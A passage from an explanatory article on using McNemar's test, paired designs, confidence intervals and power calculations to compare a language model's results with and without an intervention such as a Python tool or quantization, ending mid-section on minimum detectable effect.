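# McNemar's test and repeated-measures ANOVA for comparing a language model with and without an intervention

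## What is compared when a model is run with and without an intervention?

McNemar's test and repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA) are statistical tests for paired data, which are measurements of the same items under two or more conditions, such as the blood pressure of the same patients before and after a treatment. People who evaluate language models often collect paired data by running a model on the same tasks with and without some change. They want to know whether the change mattered or the two scores differ by chance. McNemar's test suits an evaluation in which the model attempts each task once with the change and once without it. Repeated-measures ANOVA can be used when the model attempts each task several times in each condition.

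The *intervention* is whatever the evaluator adds or changes. Each setup is a *condition*, and the *baseline* is the condition without the intervention. A *task* is one problem or test item, which the model attempts under every condition. A *run* is one independent attempt at a task under one condition, and a grader scores each run pass or fail. There are *n* tasks, with *K* runs per task under each condition. A task's *pass rate* in a condition is the share of those *K* runs that pass.

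Giving a model a Python tool is a typical intervention. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models from that year on competition mathematics problems, with and without a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run Python. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the interpreter, but the effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 45.1% to 64.4%, while GPT-4.1-mini fell from 30.0% to 28.7%.

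Longer instructions are another kind of intervention. Many software projects now keep a file called AGENTS.md, with notes for the AI agents that work on the code. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran coding agents once per task with and without such files. On a benchmark of 138 tasks, files written by a model lowered the success rate by 2% on average, and files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4%.

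An evaluator comparing a compressed model with the original hopes to find no difference. Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, which reduces the resources needed to run it but may make it worse. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares quantized models with their originals on the same examples. One lower-precision version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.79 percentage points below the original across 25,282 examples.

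The difference in results between two conditions reflects everything that differs between them, so the evaluator has to keep everything except the intervention fixed. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for everything they compare. Some differences are harder to remove. In *SkillsBench* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues tested "skills", packages of written procedures that an agent can consult, and concede that part of the gain might come from the extra text in the model's context rather than from the procedures. If the baseline runs are weeks older than the others, the company that hosts the model may also have changed it in between.

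### The worked example

The following invented dataset is small enough to check by hand. A model attempts each of 12 tasks five times without a Python tool and five times with it.

| Task | Baseline: passes out of 5 | With the tool: passes out of 5 | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | +20 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | +100 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | +60 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | +80 |
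| 7 | 2 | 1 | −20 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +20 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | −20 |
| 11 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 25 of 60 (41.7%) | 37 of 60 (61.7%) | +20 |

The tool raises the overall pass rate by 20 percentage points. Five tasks improve, two get worse and five stay the same. Tasks 4, 5 and 6 account for the whole net gain of 12 passes, because the changes in the other nine tasks sum to zero.

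Li and colleagues ran 87 tasks with and without skills on 18 combinations of model and agent software. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, but results got worse on 13 tasks. In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times with a skill and five or ten times without.

For a task *i*, write $d_i$ for its pass rate with the tool minus its pass rate at baseline. The estimated effect is the average of these differences,

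$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i = \frac{2.4}{12} = 0.20,$$

which gives every task equal weight. Kang and colleagues use the same measure and spell out a detail that is easy to miss: "Pairing is by task rather than by repetition." The third baseline run of task 7 has no partner among the five tool runs of task 7. The partners are the two sets of five.

### Why both conditions get the same tasks

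In a *paired design*, every condition is run on the same tasks. Giving each condition its own tasks can produce misleading results. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example had run the baseline only on tasks 1 to 6 and the tool only on tasks 7 to 12. The baseline would have passed 2 of 30 runs (7%) and the tool condition 22 of 30 (73%), an apparent gain of 67 points. With the halves swapped, the baseline would have passed 23 of 30 (77%) and the tool condition 15 of 30 (50%), an apparent loss of 27 points. When both conditions run on all 12 tasks, the gain is 20 points. This split is deliberately bad, because the table lists the tasks from hardest to easiest for the baseline. A random split would usually distort the result less, but it would still mix the tool's effect with the difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks.

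A paired design cancels out differences in task difficulty. A hard task lowers the pass rate both with and without the tool, and subtracting one rate from the other removes what they share. The difference $d_i$ is then the tool's effect on that task plus chance variation, because a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the two designs to exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. The 10-point gap is better evidence of a difference between the students if both took the same exam.

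The *standard error* expresses this gain in precision as a number. It is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate or, more exactly, the standard deviation the estimate would show if the evaluator could repeat the whole experiment many times. Let *A* and *B* be a task's scores in the two conditions. As Miller showed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the squared standard error of the average difference in a paired design is

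$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}{n}.$$

The covariance term is missing when each condition is run on separate tasks. Covariance is positive when the same tasks tend to be easy or hard in both conditions. This is nearly always true to some extent, which is why Miller calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance. In the worked example, the variances of the pass rates are 0.163 and 0.171 and the covariance is 0.091, so the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points. It would have been about 17 with two separate sets of 12 tasks with the same spread.

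Pairing reduces the standard error more when the two conditions produce more similar results. For two typical models with one run each on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives a standard error of 6 points unpaired and 4 points paired. A compressed model resembles its original far more closely than two typical models resemble each other. In one case from Kübler and colleagues, accuracy is near 50% and the compressed and original versions get different scores on about 10% of examples. An analyst who ignored the pairing there would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 and could easily mistake a real loss of quality for noise.

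A paired comparison therefore requires running the same tasks in both conditions and analyzing the per-task differences. An evaluator who compares only the two totals, 25 of 60 and 37 of 60, discards the information about how each task's result changed.

### Two questions the data could answer

The 20-point difference is the natural estimate both of how much the tool helped on these 12 tasks and of how much it would help on other tasks of the same kind, but its uncertainty differs between the two uses.

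For the first question the tasks are fixed, and the only source of chance is the runs. Another five attempts at task 7 with the tool might give three passes instead of one. For the second question the choice of tasks is a source of chance too. Since three tasks supply the whole net gain, a fresh set of 12 might easily contain one such task, or six. (Whether the evaluator should then pay for more tasks or for more runs depends on which question is at stake.)

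*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty intervals are wider for generalized accuracy, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

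Most evaluators care about the second question, because they'll use the model on tasks that aren't in the test. The exceptions Wang mentions are the theory part of a driving test, where the authorities publish the questions in advance, and important open problems, where the goal is to solve that particular problem. A company with 12 recurring jobs to automate would be another exception.

Answering the second question requires assuming, as Miller does, that the benchmark's questions are random draws from a large, unseen "super-population". This is rarely strictly true, because benchmark builders collect and filter tasks, and often write them by hand, rather than drawing them at random. The assumption is still useful, since without something like it a test result can't be generalized to any other task. But the population is then tasks like the ones these builders would have picked, which may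 be narrower than the population the evaluator has in mind.

### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually the claim that the intervention has no effect. For the first question, the null hypothesis would be that the tool does not change the average chance of passing these 12 tasks. For the second, it would be that the tool's average effect over the population of tasks is zero.

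The evaluator then computes a test statistic, a number that grows as the data depart from what the null hypothesis predicts. The *p-value* is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the test are true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress those other assumptions in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A p-value can be tiny because the tool works, but also because the analyst treated related observations as independent, or ran several analyses and reported the best one.

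In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, introduced by Wasserstein and Lazar, the American Statistical Association warns against two common misreadings of the p-value. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it doesn't measure the size of an effect. The compressed Llama model lost only 0.79 points, but with more than 25,000 examples the p-value for its pooled results was about 0.00002.

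By convention, a result is "significant" if the p-value falls below a cut-off the evaluator fixes in advance, usually 0.05. Kübler and colleagues follow this convention but note that the number has no deeper meaning. A *false positive*, or Type I error, is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. If the test's assumptions hold, a cut-off of 0.05 keeps the rate of false positives at 5% or less. A *Type II error* is a failure to detect an effect that exists. *Power* is the probability that the test gives a significant result when there is a real effect of a stated size.

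A non-significant result does not prove that an intervention has no effect, because the study may have had too little power to detect one. Success was 2.4% higher with the developers' AGENTS.md files (p = 0.21), which is compatible with no effect and also with a modest benefit. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) studied the same kind of file with 17 tasks and 288 runs and found no measurable change in correctness. It reported that this result could exclude only effects larger than roughly 10 to 15 points, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of 5 points.

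Greenland and colleagues describe the 95% *confidence interval* as the range of effect sizes that a test at the 0.05 cut-off would not reject. If an evaluator computed many such intervals in settings where the assumptions hold, 95% of them would contain the true effect, but this doesn't mean that any one interval has a 95% chance of containing it. In large samples the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors; with only 12 tasks the multiplier has to be somewhat larger. In the study by Kang and colleagues, one type of skill raised the pass rate by 3.8 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.1. Another raised it by 1.0 point, with an interval from −1.2 to 3.1, so it is unclear from the data whether it helps or harms. Intervals seem to be the safer way to report a result. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review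 of how people read such figures, reports that readers make fewer mistakes with estimates and intervals than with significance tests, though many still overstate what an interval guarantees.

A *two-sided test* counts departures from the null hypothesis in either direction, while a *one-sided test* counts only those in a direction the evaluator chose beforehand. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they only want to detect whether a compressed model got worse, and this halves the p-value for a given drop. For a Python tool, the two-sided test is the better default, since tools sometimes lower scores. Evaluators have to choose the test before seeing the results, because running a one-sided test in whichever direction the scores moved raises the false positive rate from the nominal 5% to about 10%.

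## How does McNemar's test compare two conditions run once per task?

When a model attempts each task once per condition, a task can end in one of four ways. The model passes it in both conditions, fails it in both, passes it only at baseline or passes it only with the intervention. A *contingency table* counts the tasks of each kind. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example had stopped after the first run in each condition, with these results:

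| | Passed with the tool | Failed with the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at baseline | *a* = 4 (tasks 9 to 12) | *b* = 1 (task 7) | 5 |
| Failed at baseline | *c* = 4 (tasks 4, 5, 6 and 8) | *d* = 3 (tasks 1 to 3) | 7 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The model passed 5 of 12 tasks at baseline (41.7%) and 8 of 12 with the tool (66.7%). The difference in accuracy is

$$\frac{a+c}{n} - \frac{a+b}{n} = \frac{c-b}{n} = \frac{4-1}{12} = 0.25.$$

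The tasks passed in both conditions cancel out, and the tasks failed in both are not in the formula, so only the five discordant pairs show which condition did better. The other seven tasks count toward *n*, so they affect the size of the difference but not its direction. If the same five disagreements had occurred among 1,200 tasks, the tool's lead would be 0.25 percentage points instead of 25.

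### Discordant tasks as coin flips

Under the null hypothesis, the tool makes no difference, so the model has the same probability *p* of passing a given task in either condition. The probability that it passes at baseline and fails with the tool is then *p*(1 − *p*), and the probability of the reverse is the same. So when a task is discordant, meaning the two outcomes differ, each condition is equally likely to be the one that passed, however hard the task is.

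The number of discordant tasks that favor the tool therefore follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *b* + *c* flips:

$$P(k \text{ tasks favor the tool}) = \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

Five flips have 32 equally likely sequences. All five tasks favor the tool in one sequence, and exactly four do in five sequences, so the probability of a result at least as favorable to the tool as the observed one is 6/32, or 0.1875. A two-sided test also counts the equally lopsided results in the baseline's favor, which doubles the probability to 0.375. This calculation is the *exact* McNemar test. If the tool did nothing, more than a third of evaluations with five discordant tasks would still split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 in one direction or the other.

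With many discordant tasks there is a shortcut. Under the null hypothesis, *c* has mean (*b* + *c*)/2 and standard deviation √(*b* + *c*)/2. The distance of *c* from its mean, measured in standard deviations, is

$$z = \frac{c - (b+c)/2}{\sqrt{b+c}\,/\,2} = \frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

As the number of flips grows, the distribution of *z* approaches the standard normal curve. Its square,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

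then approximately follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is simply the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, introduced this statistic. In run 1 it equals 9/5 = 1.8, which gives p = 0.18.

### Why the versions of the test disagree

Two other versions of the test are in use. The *continuity-corrected* version, which Edwards proposed in 1948, subtracts 1 from the absolute difference between *b* and *c* before squaring it. In run 1, this lowers the statistic to 4/5 = 0.8 and raises p from 0.18 to 0.37. The *mid-p* version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, which for run 1 gives 0.375 − 5/32 = 0.22.

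The four p-values differ in how much of the observed result's probability they count. A count can only take whole values, so the binomial distribution looks like a row of bars. With five flips the bars are wide, and the bar for the observed result holds 5/32 of the probability. The exact test counts the whole bar as "at least as extreme". The uncorrected chi-square test replaces the bars with a smooth curve and cuts it at the middle of the observed bar, so roughly half of the bar counts. The continuity correction moves the cut to the bar's inner edge, the one nearer the center of the distribution, so the whole bar counts, as in the exact test. The mid-p version uses the bars again but counts only half of the observed one. The exact and corrected p-values are therefore similar, as are the uncorrected chi-square and mid-p values.

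The choice of version can decide whether a result counts as significant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives two medical examples. One study tested 21 children for a lung complication before and after a stem cell transplant. One child had it only before and seven had it only after. The other study followed 161 patients with a blood cancer, of whom 6 were in complete response only before an additional course of treatment and 16 only after. In both studies, the chi-square and mid-p versions give p-values below 0.05, while the exact and continuity-corrected versions give p-values above it.

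| Version | Run 1 (1 against 4) | Children (1 against 7) | Cancer patients (6 against 16) | Highest false positive rate at a 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.18 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 5.37% |
| Corrected chi-square | 0.37 | 0.077 | 0.055 | 3.57% |
| Exact | 0.375 | 0.070 | 0.053 | 3.67% |
| Mid-p | 0.22 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 4.95% |

The last column comes from the same paper, in which Fagerland and colleagues compared the versions of the test across 9,595 scenarios where the null hypothesis was true. The scenarios had 10 to 100 pairs and a range of success rates and degrees of dependence within pairs. For each scenario, they enumerated every possible table and added up the probabilities of those that were significant under each version of the test, so the error rates contain no sampling noise.

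Fagerland and colleagues generally recommend the mid-p version of McNemar's test, or the uncorrected chi-square version for anyone who can accept slightly exceeding the nominal error rate. They advise against the exact and corrected versions in any situation, although textbooks traditionally recommend the exact test for small samples. The exact test never exceeds its nominal error rate, but it stays so far below it that it has less power. With 10 to 30 pairs, its false positive rate averaged 0.9% instead of 5%, though Fagerland and colleagues note that the averages lean low because the scenarios include many success rates near 0 or 100%. To detect a difference of 25 percentage points with 80% power, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average and the mid-p version needed 43. The mid-p version is not mathematically guaranteed to keep the false positive rate under 5%, but it did so in every scenario.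 The uncorrected chi-square version exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though never by much.

They also examined an exact test that does use the pairs with matching outcomes. It performed about as well as the mid-p version but is far harder to compute.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached the same recommendation with data closer to a language model evaluation. He tested on simulated pass/fail results and small samples of real benchmark results, and chose mid-p as the default for binary comparisons in his analysis package, evalstats. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, another test for paired data, had slightly more power, but it contradicted the package's confidence interval about three times as often as mid-p did and isn't meant for binary data.

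Papers differ in which version of the test they use. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) uses the continuity-corrected version on 1,444 items. The correction makes little difference when counts are large. For 100 discordant items against 140, it changes p from 0.010 to 0.012. It matters more for the paper's smallest category, which has 60 items. *PriorProof* (2026), which compares a measure of the novelty of formal proofs with language models, reports an exact p-value of 0.21 for 8 discordant items against 15. The mid-p version would give 0.15, so the conclusion is the same.

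I would use mid-p by default and keep the exact test for cases where an evaluator needs a guarantee that the false-positive rate won't exceed 5%. The evaluator should choose the version before seeing the results and name it in the write-up, since "McNemar's test, p = 0.04" could refer to any of the four.

### The fewest discordant tasks that can give a significant result

The exact test's two-sided p-value is smallest when all *m* discordant tasks favor the same condition, in which case it equals 2/2^*m*. With five discordant tasks, this minimum is 2/32 = 0.0625, so no result can be significant at the 0.05 level. With six, it is 2/64 = 0.031. Run 1 has five discordant tasks, so the exact test could not have given a significant result even if task 7 had favored the other condition.

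If one task changes in the opposite direction, at least eight must change in the expected direction for the exact p-value to fall below 0.05. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses this split to explain the test. In its example, a repair method and a simple prompt both attempt 20 problems. The method solves eight that the prompt got wrong and fails one that the prompt got right. Its success rate is therefore 35 percentage points higher, with an exact p-value of 0.039.

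The corrected chi-square version also needs at least six discordant tasks, but the other two versions have lower floors. The mid-p version gives 0.031 when five tasks out of five agree, and the uncorrected chi-square version gives 0.046 for four out of four. These p-values are too optimistic, taken literally, because four fair coins all land the same way 12.5% of the time. The overall error rates in the table stay near 5% because they average over every number of discordant pairs that could have occurred, including those too small to give a significant result. Still, a claim that depends on four tasks is weak evidence whatever its p-value. (How many tasks an evaluation needs to produce enough discordant pairs is a matter of planning.)

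### A confidence interval for the difference

McNemar's p-value depends only on *b* and *c*, so it would be the same for 12 tasks as for 1,200. A reader also needs the difference in accuracy and an interval around it. The simplest interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}.$$

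In run 1 the standard error is 17.2 points, and the interval runs from −8.7 to +58.7 points.

This formula works badly in small samples because it estimates the standard error from only a few discordant pairs. If there are none, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. If a model gave the same 12 results with and without the tool, the interval would have no width, as if the tool were certain to have no effect. The interval can also extend past 100 percentage points, which is impossible for a difference between two proportions. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* (Newcombe, 1998) gives an example with 100 pairs, of which 98 favor one side and none favor the other, where the simple interval extends to 100.7 percentage points.

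Newcombe measured *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true difference, for 9,100 combinations of underlying probabilities and sample size, with 10 to 100 pairs. Simple 95% intervals had an average coverage of only 85%. In the worst combination, they almost never contained the true difference, because discordant pairs were so rare that nearly every sample had none. For one of the replacements he proposed, now commonly called the Newcombe interval, coverage averaged 96.7% and never fell below 90%. This interval combines a Wilson interval for each condition's accuracy, with an adjustment for the correlation between the conditions. Wilson intervals can't go below 0 or above 100%. For run 1, the Newcombe interval goes from −12.0 to +53.8 points.

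A later alternative is easier to calculate by hand. Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, report that their adjusted interval performs about as well as the best available methods. The code in contingencytables' *The Wald confidence interval for the difference between paired probabilities* (2024) shows the steps. It adds 1 to *b*, 1 to *c* and 2 to *n*, as if the model had attempted two more tasks and each condition had won one, and then applies the simple formula. For run 1:

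$$\tilde b = \frac{1+1}{12+2} = 0.143, \qquad \tilde c = \frac{4+1}{12+2} = 0.357,$$

$$\tilde c - \tilde b \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde b + \tilde c - (\tilde c - \tilde b)^2}{12+2}} = 0.214 \pm 0.353.$$

The interval runs from −13.9 to +56.7 points. Its center is slightly closer to zero than the observed difference of 25 points, which is still the estimate to report. If the two conditions had agreed on all 12 tasks, the interval would run from about −20 to +20 points, which is far more sensible than an interval containing only zero.

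Language model evaluations often have so few tasks that the choice of interval matters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated paired comparisons with 3 to 100 questions. They found that simple and *bootstrap* intervals (the bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed results) were too narrow when there were few questions, and they recommend a Bayesian method instead. Arawjo compared that method with the Bonett–Price interval, which had better worst-case coverage, controlled false positives better and ran much faster. The Bonett–Price interval had at least 90% coverage in all of his settings. No bootstrap interval reached 95% coverage on paired pass/fail data, even with 100 items.

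ratesci's *Paired contrasts*, the guide to an R package for such comparisons, recommends a newer interval that adds a correction for skewness and has to be computed iteratively. For most evaluators, the Newcombe or Bonett–Price interval should be good enough. The difference between those two in run 1 is small compared with the uncertainty in either. evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

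A confidence interval and a p-value can occasionally disagree near the 0.05 cut-off because they come from different formulas, which is a reason to report both. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports an exact McNemar p-value and a Newcombe interval for its comparisons with and without interventions.

### What the test assumes

McNemar's test requires binary outcomes. If a grader gives scores from 0 to 10, the evaluator has to choose a passing score before using the test. This discards information because an improvement from 2 to 6 isn't counted if the passing score is 7.

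Each task may contribute only one pair. An evaluator who runs 12 tasks five times per condition can't treat the 60 resulting pairs as 60 tasks. *PriorProof* had a similar problem because it presented 12 of its items three times to check consistency. It correctly reduced each set of three to one result before testing, which left 76 distinct items.

The tasks also have to be independent, meaning that once the overall rates are known, the result on one task gives no information about the result on another. Babarytskyi and colleagues built the items in the Ukrainian grammar set by placing each calque (a phrase copied from Russian) in four different contexts, and they found that errors were concentrated in a small set of entrenched calques. A model is therefore likely to pass or fail the four items about a calque together, and counting them as four independent results makes the evidence look stronger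 than it is. Coding tasks from the same repository and questions about the same passage may have the same problem.

McNemar's test doesn't require the tasks to be equally difficult. Fagerland and colleagues note that a statistical model in which every pair has its own success probabilities leads to the same test statistic. The language model also doesn't have to be consistent from run to run. It passes task 8 in three of five runs in both conditions, yet in run 1 the task counts in the tool's favor. Such chance differences add noise, but if the tool has no effect, they are equally likely to favor either condition, and the coin-flip calculation already allows for that.

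### Common mistakes

Many evaluators compare the two totals with an ordinary chi-square test, which treats them as results from two separate groups of tasks. *Biostatistics*, a tutorial on 2 × 2 tables, shows why this is wrong using data on 156 patients before and after back surgery. The share who could walk more than 500 meters rose from 40.4% to 51.3%. These figures are correlated because they come from the same patients, so the tutorial applies McNemar's test to the 37 patients who improved and the 20 who got worse, which gives p = 0.024. The ordinary chi-square test without a correction would give p = 0.053, so ignoring the pairing would hide an effect here.

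An evaluator has to save the result of every task under both conditions, because no test can recover the paired changes from the totals alone. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 tasks at baseline and 60 with a tool. The mid-p value is 0.001 if the tool fixed 10 tasks and broke none, but 0.16 if it fixed 30 and broke 20. Comparing the error bars of the two accuracies by eye also ignores these paired changes. *The Cost of Language* (2026), which tests an intervention on multimodal models, reports separate intervals for the accuracies but states that they describe each condition alone. Its McNemar tests use the paired changes.

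Run 1's mid-p value of 0.22 does not show that the two conditions are equal, since the Bonett–Price interval includes both a 14-point loss and a 57-point gain from the tool. An evaluator who wants to show that a change is harmless should first decide how large a difference would matter, say 3 points. Newcombe describes how to test for equivalence using an interval. To show equivalence at the 5% level, the whole 90% interval has to lie between −3 and +3 points.

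An intervention can change the results on individual tasks even when the true difference in accuracy is zero. If it fixed 20 tasks and broke 20 others, McNemar's statistic would be zero and the accuracies would match. For someone who depends on one of the broken tasks, the counts *b* and *c* are more informative than the p-value. Reporting both counts along with *n* also lets readers recalculate every version of the test.

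## How many tasks does McNemar's test need?

Run 1 of the worked example produced five discordant tasks, too few for the exact test to give a significant result however they split. An evaluator can avoid this by estimating the required number of tasks before running anything. The estimate depends on the significance cut-off, the desired power, the smallest difference worth detecting and the share of tasks likely to be discordant.

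Let $p_b$ be the probability that the model passes a task only at baseline, and $p_c$ the probability that it passes only with the intervention. The true difference in accuracy is $d = p_c - p_b$ (not the cell count *d* in the contingency table), and its estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{(p_b + p_c - d^2)/n}$. A two-sided result is significant at the 0.05 level when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But the estimate varies around *d*, and in 20% of evaluations it falls short of *d* by more than 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power, *d* therefore has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

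$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,(p_b + p_c - d^2)}{d^2},$$

where $z_{\alpha/2}$ = 1.96 and $z_\beta$ = 0.84 for these choices.

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. If 30% of tasks are discordant, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.30 − 0.01)/0.01, or 228 tasks. If 15% are discordant, it gives 110.

| True difference | 5% discordant | 15% discordant | 30% discordant |
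|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 974 | 2,936 | 5,879 |
| 5 points | 150 | 464 | 935 |
| 10 points | impossible | 110 | 228 |
| 20 points | impossible | impossible | 52 |

Some combinations are impossible because accuracy can't change by 20 points if only 15% of tasks change their result. Halving the difference in accuracy roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed.

In the worked example, the pass rates imply that, averaged over the tasks, a single pair of runs has about a 28% chance that only the run with the tool passes and an 8% chance that only the baseline run passes. The evaluator would need about 62 tasks like these to detect this 20-point difference. With 12 tasks, the mid-p test would detect it about 11% of the time.

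The formula suits the mid-p and uncorrected chi-square versions of the test. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) simulated five paired tests with 500 tasks, choosing the true difference so that the formula predicted 80% power. Median power was 79% for the mid-p test, the uncorrected chi-square test and the bootstrap. It was 76% for the exact and continuity-corrected tests, which missed the 80% target by more than 10 points in the worst setting. All five tests kept the false positive rate within about 1 point of 5%. The exact test therefore needs somewhat more tasks than the formula gives. For a 15-point difference, Fagerland and colleagues estimate that it needs 113 pairs on average, compared with 104 for the mid-p test.

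### Why more disagreement makes a difference harder to detect

Detecting the same accuracy gain takes twice as many tasks at 30% discordance as at 15%, even though McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. Suppose the intervention gains a net 20 tasks out of 200, raising accuracy by 10 points. If 30 tasks are discordant, the split is 25 to 5, and if 60 are, it is 40 to 20. Getting 25 heads in 30 coin flips is much stronger evidence of a biased coin than getting 40 in 60. In the formula for *z*, the surplus stays at 20 while the chance variation, √(*b* + *c*), grows from 5.5 to 7.7, so the p-value rises from 0.0003 to 0.01.

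The extra 30 discordant tasks split evenly, so they add noise without adding to the difference. If they had split 25 to 5 as well, they would have strengthened the evidence. Kübler and colleagues note in their analysis of power that a larger share of discordant items lowers power when the difference in accuracy is fixed, but raises it when the split is fixed.

McNemar's test needs the fewest tasks when the intervention never breaks a task. Every discordant task is then a gain, so the share of discordant tasks equals *d*, and the formula gives about 71 tasks for a 10-point improvement. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026), which tests methods that replace a language model's answer when the model seems unsure of it, assumes this case in its sample sizes. For the exact test, it gives 78 tasks for a 10-point improvement and 157 for a 5-point improvement. With 60 tasks, the power to detect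 a 5-point improvement would be only 7.9%. These sample sizes are minimums, because a real intervention usually breaks some tasks too. At 15% discordance, a 5-point improvement requires 464 tasks, about three times the 157 needed when nothing breaks.

### Estimating the discordance in advance

The share of discordant tasks depends on how similar the two conditions are and how much the model's results vary from run to run. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for factors that sway a model's decisions without the model mentioning them, found that 5 to 20% of its pairs were discordant. For the quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Kübler and colleagues tested, the share was 4 to 13%, and for a pruned version, which has some of the model's weights removed, it was 21%. A tool that changes how the model works on a task may produce a larger share. In the worked example, the expected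 share is 35%.

A small pilot with the actual model and intervention is a better guide than any of these figures, though 20 tasks will give only a rough estimate. Without a pilot, the evaluator can assume the two outcomes on a task are uncorrelated, which is pessimistic because hard tasks tend to be hard in both conditions. For accuracies of 40% and 50%, this assumption gives 50% discordance, which requires 385 tasks.

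The evaluator can't control how many pairs will be discordant. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of Arabic-language answers, therefore reports power for a range of discordant counts. One of its tests compares refusals of paired requests that differ only in the group they mention. If 30% of 50 pairs are discordant, the exact test uses only those 15 pairs and needs an underlying split of about 84 to 16 to reach 80% power. The planned number of pairs for this test rose from 30 to 50 after the power analysis.

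High baseline accuracy can also leave too few errors for the test to detect an improvement. An intervention that only corrects wrong answers can't produce more discordant pairs than there were wrong answers at baseline. In one of Sethi's experiments, the model got 56 of 60 school mathematics problems right at baseline. Correcting all four errors and breaking nothing would have given an exact p-value of 0.125, so even a perfect method could not have reached significance. Counting the baseline errors before running the second condition would have revealed the problem.

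### A factor-of-two mistake with power calculators

Many power calculators ask for two accuracies and assume separate groups of tasks. Multiplying the number of tasks they return by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between a task's outcomes in the two conditions, can give half the correct number.

In Kotawala's example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the test needs 1,028 tasks. The shortcut uses Cohen's *h*, a standardized difference between two proportions. Dividing 7.85 by *h*² gives 736, and multiplying by 0.70 gives 515. This is too low because 7.85/*h*² accounts for chance variation in only one of the two accuracies, while the difference between them is affected by variation in both. When the accuracies are close together, the shortcut gives almost exactly half the required number at any correlation.

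Kotawala attributes the figure of 736 to Cohen's 1988 textbook, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr. This seems doubtful for pwr, because its two-sample function normally includes the missing factor of two and should return about 1,471. The adjustment correctly reduces that figure to about 1,030. Evaluators may want to check whether their tool returns 736 or 1,471.

Some plans for paired evaluations use the formula for a single proportion. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), which compares language models with and without an added safety layer, sets a minimum of 197 conversations per model, based on *h* = 0.20. This equals 7.85/*h*², rounded up, which is right for paired data only if the correlation between paired outcomes is about 0.5. With no correlation, the study would need about 393 conversations per model.

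The simplest way to avoid the problem is to use a calculator made for McNemar's test. G\*Power has one, as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains. Its inputs are the share of discordant pairs and the odds ratio, $p_c/p_b$, which are 0.30 and 2 in the 228-task example.

### How small a difference can existing benchmarks detect?

The formula can also be turned around. For a fixed number of tasks, the *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that the test would detect with 80% power, approximately

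$$d_{\min} \approx 2.80\sqrt{\frac{p_b + p_c}{n}}.$$

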